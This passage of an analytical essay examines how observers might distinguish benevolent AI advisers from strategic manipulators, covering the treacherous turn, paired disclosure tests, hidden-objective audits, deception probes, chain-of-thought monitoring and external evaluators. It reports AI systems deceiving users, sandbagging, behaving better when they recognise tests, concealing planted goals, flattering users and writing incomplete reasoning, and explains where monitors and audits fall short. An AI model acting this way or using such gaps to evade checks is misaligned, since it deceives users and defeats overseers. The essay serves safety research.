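| One ordinary helpful act | 99% | 98% | 80.2% |
| A hundred ordinary helpful acts | 37% | 13% | 92% |
| One conflict of interest, handled well | 95% | 30% | 93% |
| One conflict of interest, handled badly | 5% | 70% | 22% |

One conversation in which the interests of the client and the insurer diverge is therefore slightly stronger evidence than a hundred in which they don't. Even the 92 per cent is generous, because it assumes a perfect record. A benevolent system of this kind would slip once in a hundred acts on average, and one slip would leave the observer's confidence at about 85 per cent.

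The more skilled a strategic system is, the less we can learn about its intentions from its helpfulness. If it managed to be helpful only 90 per cent of the time, a hundred helpful acts would raise the odds of benevolence to about 55,000 to 1. At 98 per cent, they would raise the odds to only 11 to 1, and at 99 per cent the odds would not change.

The calculation also assumes that the acts are independent, but they may all have the same cause. Suppose that of a hundred systems, 80 are benevolent, ten are strategic and careless, and ten are strategic but never slip while anyone is checking. Tests can weed out the careless ten, which raises the observer's confidence that a system that passes is benevolent from 80 per cent to 80 in 90, or about 89 per cent. More testing can't raise it further, because the other ten strategic systems pass every test.

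### Signals that any capable system can afford

An observer might look instead for conduct that requires a greater sacrifice from a strategic system than from a benevolent one. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) worked out when a costly signal is informative. In his example, an employer can't tell which applicants would produce 2 units of value and which 1. Education adds nothing to their output, but a unit of it costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones only 0.5.

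Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive applicant who studies keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 after the cost of studying, which is more than the 1 they would get without it. A less productive applicant would keep only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they are better off not studying. Only productive applicants get the qualification, so the employer can rely on it to identify them.

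Now suppose the requirement is only 0.4 units, half the applicants are productive, and the employer pays the average output of 1.5 to anyone who meets it. The less productive applicants keep 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, which is more than the wage of 1 for those without the qualification. Everyone studies, so the employer can't tell which applicants are productive, but any applicant who stopped studying would be worse off.

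Economists call the first outcome separating and the second pooling. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) illustrates the terms with Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's model of insurance. Customers would pool if they all bought the same policy. They separate if high-risk customers pay more for full cover while low-risk customers accept a deductible in return for a lower premium. The deductible deters people who expect to claim, so a customer's choice reveals a risk that the insurer can't observe.

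An ordinary helpful answer is a pooling signal, meaning one that systems with different aims all send. A capable model can write an accurate, sympathetic reply about as easily whatever its aims are, and a strategic system also benefits from the reply because it brings the user back. Spence noticed that education could similarly stop working as a signal if it paid so well compared with its cost that everybody got a lot of it.

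Signals that take little effort can also make honest ones less useful. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) models a professor who writes recommendation letters. A strong letter for a typical student takes 4 units of effort, and the reader considers the letter with probability 2/3. When an AI assistant cuts the effort to 1, that probability falls to 1/6, because the reader can deter undeserved praise only by ignoring most letters. Students get fewer jobs, and the professor is worse off too, since nobody can be sure that the AI didn't write the letter. Patient attention may be becoming less informative in the same way, since an hour of a chatbot's time is much weaker evidence of taking a client seriously than an hour of a busy adviser's time.

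According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), a robot that lets a person overrule it gives up more the further its aims are from that person's. Its willingness to ask for human input could therefore distinguish a benevolent system from a strategic one. But counting how often it asks isn't enough, because a strategic system could ask when it expects agreement and act alone when it doesn't. An insurer's chatbot might ask the client about the payment date and contact address, then choose the policy with the highest commission without asking.

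### The treacherous turn

A signal can also stop distinguishing benevolent systems from strategic ones when circumstances change. Bostrom describes the most extreme version of this worry, the "treacherous turn", in a passage from *Superintelligence* published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. An AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own aims once it is strong enough. Until then, it may become more cooperative as it gets smarter, so people conclude from years of good data that smarter systems are safer, even though all the data come from when the AI needed their goodwill.

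The AI need not have planned any of this. Bostrom imagines a system whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by giving useful answers, being charming and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to work out that it could do so by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its goal has not changed, and "I want to make you happy" would have been an honest answer if someone had asked about it in the early years. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar point about trade. A weak agent may seem to have other people's interests at heart because it gains more by cooperating than by fighting, but that may change once it is strong.

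No existing system is known to be able to overpower everyone who might stop it. But to turn against people in a milder way, a system needs only options it didn't have before. Suppose a chatbot has given a client sound advice about £20 policies for a year, and she then lets it manage her pension. Its record shows how it behaves when it has little to gain from misleading her. Models can also sometimes recognise a test, as *Institutional AI* (2026) notes, so a high score is consistent with both good and deceptive aims.

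### Mistaking ability for goodwill

People seldom work out the odds before they trust someone. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) distinguishes three qualities that make a person seem trustworthy. Ability is skill in a particular area. Benevolence is how much the person seems to want to do good to the truster, apart from any motive of profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. All three are perceptions, so people can judge a swindler to be highly benevolent.

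Ability, integrity and benevolence can vary independently. In one of their examples, an employee wonders whether to tell a mentor about her mistakes. A brilliant and honourable mentor with no attachment to her might use what she says to help the company at her expense. A mentor who wishes her well but knows too little about office politics might tell the wrong people and damage her career.

A chatbot advising a client on insurance shows its ability in almost every reply. It explains an exclusion clearly, remembers her children's ages and finds the right words about her father. The last two feel like kindness, but they are also skills that an adviser would need to exploit her fear. She would learn more about the chatbot's benevolence if it told her not to buy anything.

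Mayer and colleagues expect benevolence to matter more to trust as a relationship develops, because people learn about each other's goodwill through their dealings. That is plausible for coworkers, whose interests conflict whenever someone has to take the blame for a missed deadline. But a user can have a thousand conversations with a chatbot without noticing one conflict of interest. Her trust may grow with every conversation, even though nearly all of them are evidence of the chatbot's ability rather than its benevolence.

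Reliable behaviour doesn't establish benevolence either. Mayer and colleagues point out that a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, and that someone can be consistently self-serving. They add that people can cooperate without trust if their motives coincide, or if someone else will punish deceit. Much everyday use of AI is like this. A user who wants a paragraph translated needs the system to be capable and has little reason to worry about its benevolence. But it would be a mistake to treat a thousand good translations as a reason to let the same system decide something on which its developer's interests conflict with hers.

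### When the judge is the person being persuaded

Users often have to judge a chatbot's intentions themselves, and a chatbot that can change a user's mind about insurance may also be able to change their mind about the chatbot. Users tend to trust sycophantic models more, and people have rated a model's arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than its arguments against them. In Sabour and colleagues' emotional scenarios, participants found the agent with a hidden aim helpful almost as often as the neutral one. If an observer were 80 per cent confident that an agent was neutral, hearing that a user had found it helpful should raise that confidence to only 80.1 per cent.

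Users may not notice the influence. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments on writing tools that suggest how to finish a sentence, which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. One group wrote without help. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words and could accept them by pressing the tab key. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

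People who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone, equivalent to roughly 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The suggestions also had more effect than the list. About 30 per cent of the people who saw them accepted none, but even this group's opinions were closer to the AI's. (Since they chose for themselves to reject the suggestions, the size of their shift is less certain than that of the whole group.)

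The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so the researchers could see whose opinions had changed. The AI was GPT-4, a model from 2023. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, it leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. The opinions of people who wrote alone did not move towards the AI's positions, but those of people who saw its suggestions did. Most of the people who saw the suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and a majority firmly denied that it had influenced them.

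The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls this kind of influence "the subtlest of manipulations".

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, though, a warning about ChatGPT's bias reduced the chatbot's influence, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. But its readers then faced an opponent whose arguments they could reject. A person writing her own essay has no such opponent, and she may adjust her opinion to fit what she has written or find the suggested arguments easier to remember. The experiments weren't designed to establish the mechanism, and they didn't test whether the shift lasted. Williams-Ceci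 suspects that a warning might need to appear beside each suggestion, which would fit the success of the labels on individual replies in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*.

These models are old, and completing sentences is a much narrower task than giving advice. But the participants' sincere denials matter if we want to judge an AI's intentions by asking its users. A user who says that a system is fair and has never influenced her may believe this because of the system's influence.

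### Suspicion that nothing can refute

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher compares an argument about God with Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue other goals. When a deer dies slowly and unseen in a forest fire, its suffering seems pointless, which looks like evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so the suffering may not be pointless. In the same way, if an AI could be planning a treacherous turn, we can't conclude from its seemingly benevolent behaviour that it is benevolent.

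Sceptical theists hold that terrible suffering might always serve some unknown good. Critics object that a believer who finds an injured child would then have no way of knowing whether to help. Danaher sees a similar danger in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom suggests that an AI might deliberately fail tests to hide its abilities, or even break down in a way that reassures its engineers, so that they put more trust in a successor with the same goals. Good behaviour, incompetence and failure are then all compatible with treachery. Danaher notes that, for all we know, a self-driving car could already be biding its time, and he warns of a "paralysing suspicion".

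Danaher draws two opposite arguments from this. One is that the treacherous turn leads to absurd beliefs, so we should drop or revise the idea and keep relying on careful tests, just as in everyday life we rightly ignore David Hume's argument that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. The other is that a superintelligent system really might think in ways we can't follow, in which case we should worry even more than Bostrom does and stop AI research altogether. Danaher uses the conflict to argue that the debate needs a better standard for which possibilities to take seriously.

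The comparison with Hume isn't entirely fair to Bostrom. We have no good reason to expect the sun to stop rising, but a strategic system has an identifiable reason to behave well until it can do better by behaving badly. Bostrom's suspicion therefore leads to a prediction that the system's behaviour will change when it no longer needs people's approval. Danaher's objection is stronger when every possible result fits the theory, because the fact that a treacherous system could have produced a result doesn't show that one probably did.

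Someone who becomes more suspicious whatever happens also breaks a rule of probability. As with the judge in the prosecutor example, an observer's possible beliefs after seeing the evidence, weighted by their probability, must average to her initial belief. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is strategic and a 90 per cent chance that it will behave well. If good behaviour raises her suspicion to 22 per cent, bad behaviour must lower it to 2 per cent, because 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 2 = 20. Good conduct can sometimes be evidence of cunning, as when a con man is more attentive than a real friend would be, but then an occasional thoughtless remark must count in a person's favour.

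Researchers who claim to have found bad intentions in a model face the same requirement. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to study misalignment, proposes that they write down at least one prediction that could turn out false and one competing explanation they tried to rule out. It applies this to detectors meant to find deceptive intent in a model's internal activity, testing them on a model that has the harmless task of translating or paraphrasing false statements. A model had written these statements, such as a claim that the human eye can see evil spirits, under instructions to deceive. If a detector still flags deception during the harmless task, it may be responding to the falsehood and not to any intention to deceive.

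A benevolent system and a strategic one would be about equally likely to give skilled, helpful answers. The trusting user and the suspicious critic both take such answers as proof of what they already believed, without asking how likely the answers would be if they were wrong. Unless they can look at something other than behaviour, another hundred helpful answers should hardly change either of their minds. They could still agree on what evidence would change their minds, such as whether the insurer's chatbot tells a client about her free cover when it expects nobody to find out.

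## What evidence can separate benevolence from skilled manipulation?

A tester can find out whether the insurer's chatbot would tell a client about her free cover by putting it in that position many times and counting how often it does. This is a divergence test, because the client's interest differs from the company's. Such cases are much better evidence than ordinary helpful answers, but a single case is hard to interpret, since a chatbot that doesn't mention the free cover may have overlooked it.

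### Conduct

A paired test addresses that explanation by running the same case twice and changing only one thing. For example, a tester could write 200 files in which a client asks whether to buy the insurer's life policy. Each file would include one strong reason not to buy it, such as free cover through the client's employer.

The chatbot answers each client in four versions of the conversation, which differ in two sentences. Its standing instructions include either "the company earns a commission on each sale" or "the company earns the same fee whatever the client buys". The client's message includes either "my sister is an accountant and will check this" or "I'm deciding tonight on my own". No version tells the chatbot to sell anything, because the experiment would then test obedience.

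Scorers, who aren't told which version they are reading, record whether each answer states the decisive fact clearly enough for the client to act on it. They also record where the fact appears and how it is worded, because Giannouris and colleagues found that models slant order and wording more than they leave facts out. Two more sets of pairs serve as checks. In one, only the company's name changes, which shows how much answers vary by chance. In the other, the employer's cover is about to end, so a chatbot that gives the same advice as before isn't taking the client's situation into account.

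The tester writes down in advance what would count against benevolence: a lower disclosure rate when a sale pays, above all when nobody will check. Suppose these are the results (the figures are invented):

| Answers that disclose the decisive fact | Fixed fee | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Her sister will check | 94% | 92% |
| Nobody will check | 93% | 71% |

The commission lowered disclosure by 2 points when the sister was checking and by 22 when she wasn't, a difference of 20 points with a margin of error of about 9. The chatbot had the same facts in all four versions and could evidently explain them, so ignorance and clumsiness don't account for the result. If the commission had lowered disclosure equally in both cases, the chatbot would still have failed, but there would have been no sign that it was responding to the risk of being caught.

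The remaining innocent-sounding explanation is that the model may have continued in the character of a high-pressure salesperson without planning anything, because a commission and a client deciding alone at night may resemble the text of such sales calls. The model would still not meet the functional definition of benevolence, though developers might fix a habit differently from a plan.

The tester can also vary the audience. If a brother and sister each describe the same quarrel from their own side, and the chatbot assures both that they were right, it has given at least one of them bad advice. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for sycophancy, among other propensities, all the models except OpenAI's o3 were sycophantic to some degree towards simulated users (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*).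 Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for hidden aims, measured how often models lied, withheld information or deliberately underperformed in 26 kinds of test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that training on a written set of rules against such covert actions cut them from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent in o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. But the models often remarked in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed those remarks and less common when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving better because they recognised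 the tests. Replaying real conversations with one sentence changed would make a paired test harder to recognise, but the results still wouldn't be conclusive.

### Outcomes

Researchers can study a system's effects on its users rather than its behavior. The obvious measure is whether users' beliefs become more accurate. The size of a change in belief doesn't show this, since GPT-4o shifted people about equally far when it argued for conspiracy theories and when it argued against them.

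Average accuracy can mislead too. Suppose a client has to estimate six things that bear on her decision, each on a 0-to-100 scale. Correcting the first three estimates would make her more inclined to buy, and correcting the other three would make her less inclined. She starts off wrong by 20 points on each. After the conversation, she is wrong by only 4 points on the first three, but still by 20 on the rest. Her average error has fallen from 20 points to 12, and every statement she heard may have been true. But someone who wanted her to choose well would have corrected all six estimates. Researchers should therefore also test the beliefs that the system's owner would prefer people not to correct.

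If people end up more accurate on both halves, the system has not successfully deceived them about those questions, but it may be honest only because honesty currently suits it. Bad outcomes are also ambiguous, because a well-meaning adviser who misunderstands the policy can mislead a client as badly as a swindler can.

A second measure is whether people still endorse the change after learning how it came about. The client is told who paid for the advice, what the chatbot was trying to achieve and what it left out, and then says whether she still wants the policy. Unlike the disclosure test, which depends on what the influencer would be comfortable admitting, this measure depends on the person influenced. GPT-4o's persuasion clearly failed it in the conspiracy experiments. Once people learned that the model's evidence was false, their average belief in the theory fell below where it had started.

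But the influence can itself produce the endorsement. In the experiments with biased writing suggestions, telling people about the bias immediately afterwards did not undo the shift in their opinions, so they may have been standing by views they would never have formed on their own.

A comparison group would help here. Suppose 45 per cent of people who talked to the chatbot still want the policy after the full disclosure, compared with 20 per cent of people who read the same disclosure without having talked to the chatbot. (These figures are also invented.) The disclosed facts can't explain the 25-point difference, because both groups have them. Something in the conversation must explain it, perhaps pressure, or perhaps encouragement to face a decision people had been putting off. This kind of test also can't identify every case of manipulation. The woman whose friends secretly arranged for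 her to read about the calories in alcohol might be grateful when she found out, but on Susser and colleagues' account they would still have manipulated her.

### Origins

How an AI system was trained and who pays for it are evidence of how likely it is to manipulate people, even before an observer has seen how it behaves. Similarly, an adviser on commission has a reason to oversell, even if he never does.

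OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda, and describes it as an expected result of training AI systems to trade off competing objectives. It compares a scheming AI to a stock trader who wants to earn as much as possible. The trader may earn more by breaking the law, and if he hides it well, he looks as law-abiding as an honest colleague.

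Some evidence suggests that training can change whose preferences a model serves. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which, as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly favoured the preferences of whatever was grading them over the user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. This would be harmless if the grader rewarded sound advice, but not if it rewarded sales or approval.

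Users can seldom work out a system's incentives from the conversation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) describes a shopping experiment in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products. Fewer than a quarter of participants noticed the steering, and labelling the products "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the steering. So evidence about a system's incentives has to come from training records and contracts, most of which are private.

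A training record that shows no reward for sales, approval or time spent talking would rule out one common source of manipulation, but the model could still have learned manipulative habits from its training text. If the record does show such rewards, that doesn't prove the model manipulates anyone, since it may never have discovered that manipulation earns them. Training against deception isn't conclusive evidence of benevolence either. OpenAI warns that trying to train out scheming may teach a model to scheme more carefully.

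### Audits of hidden objectives

Researchers can plant a hidden aim in a model to test whether an inspection would find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to please reward models, the programs that score replies during training. They trained it on documents that described 52 invented biases in these programs, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it didn't belong. Claude came to exploit even biases it hadn't been trained to exploit, and it concealed its objective when asked.

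Four teams had three days to investigate the model without being told its hidden objective. The three teams that found it had access to the model's internal workings and its training data, and used several methods, including searching that data and looking for patterns in the model's activity. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. One failure is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if a model's good conduct can hide its aim.

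In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same problem to AI agents. A single agent identified the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. *AuditBench*, published in 2026, extended the method to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. The agents did best with tools for questioning the models from outside in varied ways. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but less than the first audit might suggest.

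These rates determine how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose an observer puts the chance that a model has a hidden objective at 20 per cent, and auditors never raise false alarms. If auditors find 75 per cent of hidden objectives, a clean audit lowers that chance to about 6 per cent. If they find 42 per cent, it lowers the chance to about 13 per cent, and if they find 13 per cent, to only about 18 per cent.

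Real audits could be harder than these exercises. The auditors knew they were taking part in an exercise, and the researchers had planted definite objectives, whereas an aim that emerged in ordinary training might be vaguer. Safety training can also obscure an existing aim without removing it. In the study by OpenAI and Apollo, researchers gave a model the hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical GPT-5. According to The Decoder, later training suppressed the sabotage, but some prompts brought it back.

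### Representations of deception

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for deception directly, usually with a probe. To build one, they record the activity while the model produces honest and dishonest statements, then find a weighted sum of the recorded values that is high for the dishonest statements and low for the honest ones. They can then use the probe to score new replies.

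In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo built probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat, the probes caught between 95 and 99 per cent of deceptive replies in tests such as one where the model concealed insider trading. The team still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

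Some arithmetic helps explain this caution. If 100 replies in a million are deceptive, the probe will catch at least 95 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. The probe would be useful for choosing which replies to investigate, but its flags alone would be a very poor basis for concluding that a model is deceptive.

Even a correct flag for deception needs interpreting, because a model has to represent deception in some way to write a novel about a swindler, warn a user about a scam or translate a politician's lie. Finding that representation shows that the model can tell deception from honesty, which is part of understanding people, but not that it is deceiving anyone.

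The evidence is stronger if the pattern is active when the model's own reply misleads someone but inactive when it only describes or translates a falsehood, and stronger still if changing the pattern changes the behaviour. For example, strengthening OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it improved the misaligned models. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent a scenario as fake or suspicious. The model then behaved worse in some tests, so its good results had depended partly on those representations.

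None of this shows the purpose of the deception. One adviser might pretend to have children to persuade a client to buy insurance she needs, while another might do it for the commission. Both are knowingly lying, so the same pattern might be active in a model playing either of them. A probe trained on lies might also miss a model that misleads people using only true statements.

Probes may be most useful when combined with a paired test. If the chatbot leaves out the free cover only when a sale pays, and probes of its internal activity show that it represented both the cover and the client's ignorance of it, then the omission was not an oversight. We would still have to infer its goal from its choices across many cases.

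### Stated reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is informative to an observer because difficult problems take several steps, and the model uses the steps it has written to work out the next. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* quotes a description of this as a "happy coincidence", because developers introduced the reasoning to improve results in mathematics and code and also got a view of how the models work.

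If a model writes "she doesn't know about the free cover, so I'll leave it out", that is much stronger evidence of manipulation than the omission alone. The experiment with the remarks about being tested also showed that stated reasoning can affect behavior, since editing it changed what the models did.

A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models the same questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. In the study by OpenAI and Apollo, some models cited the rules against covert action correctly and broke them anyway, while others misquoted the rules to justify what they were doing. The reasoning also contained odd terms that the models used consistently but people found hard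 to interpret.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its models' stated reasoning had become a less reliable guide to understanding them. It then fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been among the more outspoken people inside the company about how hard it was to monitor GPT-6 Astra, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The three also worried that new model designs could make systems harder to understand. OpenAI said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. Its research leaders said they agreed that the industry should keep frontier models monitorable.

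So a plan to manipulate someone, found in a model's reasoning, is strong evidence of manipulation, but the absence of such a plan is weaker evidence of benevolence than it used to be. Even an incriminating plan needs checking against what the model does next, because it may belong to a character the model is playing.

### Warnings for users

Ordinary users have no access to probes or training records, but software that monitors the conversation and warns them might help. *AI Watchdog* tested one such tool, an animated dog that reacts when a separate model detects manipulation. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, favoured particular brands, claimed human feelings, changed content without being asked or gave harmful guidance.

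| Group | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No warnings | 71.7% |
| Warning at the moment of manipulation | 53.7% |
| The same warning, plus a required written response | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning made a statistically significant difference. Briefing people on the tactics beforehand didn't, whether or not they also had to respond during the conversation. Each of the five groups had only about 30 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

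The participants could also flag replies they thought were manipulative, but 80 per cent never flagged one. The plain warnings didn't significantly change that, although they made people less likely to do what the chatbot recommended. People flagged the chatbot's claims to have human feelings more often than any other tactic, 14.0 per cent of the time, yet they still followed 73.3 per cent of the recommendations that came with them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that noticing a tactic and resisting it may be distinct.

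The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also named the adviser's hidden aim, which may explain its large effect on beliefs. In early interviews, labels on individual replies worked better than a panel listing every tactic, which people found overwhelming. One interviewee already had "the feeling that it was trying to push me" and valued having a name for it. In the main experiment, people who saw the disclosures also rated the adviser as less ethical, less reliable and less well-intentioned.

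They were right, but every adviser in the experiment was manipulative. If the interface lowered people's opinion of honest advisers by as much, it would not help them tell honest advisers from manipulative ones. Researchers still need to test the same interface with an adviser that has no hidden aim, include the occasional false alarm that any real detector would produce, and see whether people keep trusting the adviser.

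### Outside scrutiny

The companies hold most of the evidence about origins and internals, so outsiders need their permission to examine it. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, independent researchers who would work inside the company with employee-like access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model, as outsiders usually had, could not have caught that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because the attack arose much earlier in development.

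Anthropic has given the broadest access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data and the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

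Other evaluators have less freedom or less independence. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, is paid for the work and already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

In a separate METR project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others speed up. METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. In a companion review,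 it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both documents concern the speed of AI research, so they contain little about any model's intentions.

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, comes closer to that question. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests don't provoke such subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR, Transluce and Goodfire have narrower tasks.

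Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, notes in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replies that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can still state publicly what it was unable to assess.

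In early December, Apollo's Alex Meinke said OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, which included the company's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that neither side had identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. If Apollo's access stopped at one stage of training, it could hardly judge the claim about internal use.

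Even with full access, Apollo could miss manipulation that a developer intends, because it is checking whether models work against their developers' intentions. A chatbot that keeps a lonely woman talking because its developer wants her to stay could pass on all four claims. To examine such cases, evaluators would need to see what the developer rewards, run paired tests on its products and have the right to publish findings about the developer itself.

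| Evidence | How it works | Found so far | Can rule out | Leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence and paired tests | Vary who gains, who asks or who checks, and compare answers | Most models in the 2025 cross-company tests were somewhat sycophantic; awareness of tests changes conduct | Ignorance or lack of skill, if only the incentive changes the answer | After a fail, habit or plan; after a pass, recognition of the test |
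| Accuracy of beliefs | Compare users' beliefs with the facts, including facts the owner would rather they missed | GPT-4o could move people towards or away from the truth | Successful deception on the questions measured | Honesty that happens to pay; well-meant mistakes |
| Later endorsement | Reveal the aim, method and omissions, then ask again | People dropped beliefs based on exposed falsehoods, but kept opinions shaped by biased suggestions | Change that depended on concealment, if people keep it | Endorsement that the influence itself produced |
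| Origins | Examine rewards, training data and payment | Models can come to favour their grader's preferences | Particular incentives, if the records are complete | Habits learned from text; incentives the model never acts on |
| Audits | Search for an objective, after practice on planted ones | Three of four human teams succeeded; AI agents managed 13%, or 42% when pooled | Objectives like those that auditors reliably find | Vaguer aims, and any the audit misses |
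| Internal representations | Detect or alter patterns linked to deception | Probes caught 95–99% of deceptive replies in tests | Oversight, if the model had registered the omitted fact | The purpose of the deception; misleading truths |
| Stated reasoning | Read what the model writes before it answers | Often informative, sometimes incomplete, and less dependable by 2026 | An accidental omission, if the model planned it and then did it | Aims it never wrote down; role-play |
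| Warnings for users | Flag tactics or name the hidden aim | Less compliance in AI Watchdog and less belief change in DISARM | Little about intentions | General distrust that honest advisers would also suffer |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access to records, models and staff | METR has broad access at Anthropic; Apollo disputes its access at OpenAI | Selective reporting by the company, if access and publication are free enough | Whatever lies outside the agreed scope, including aims the company shares |
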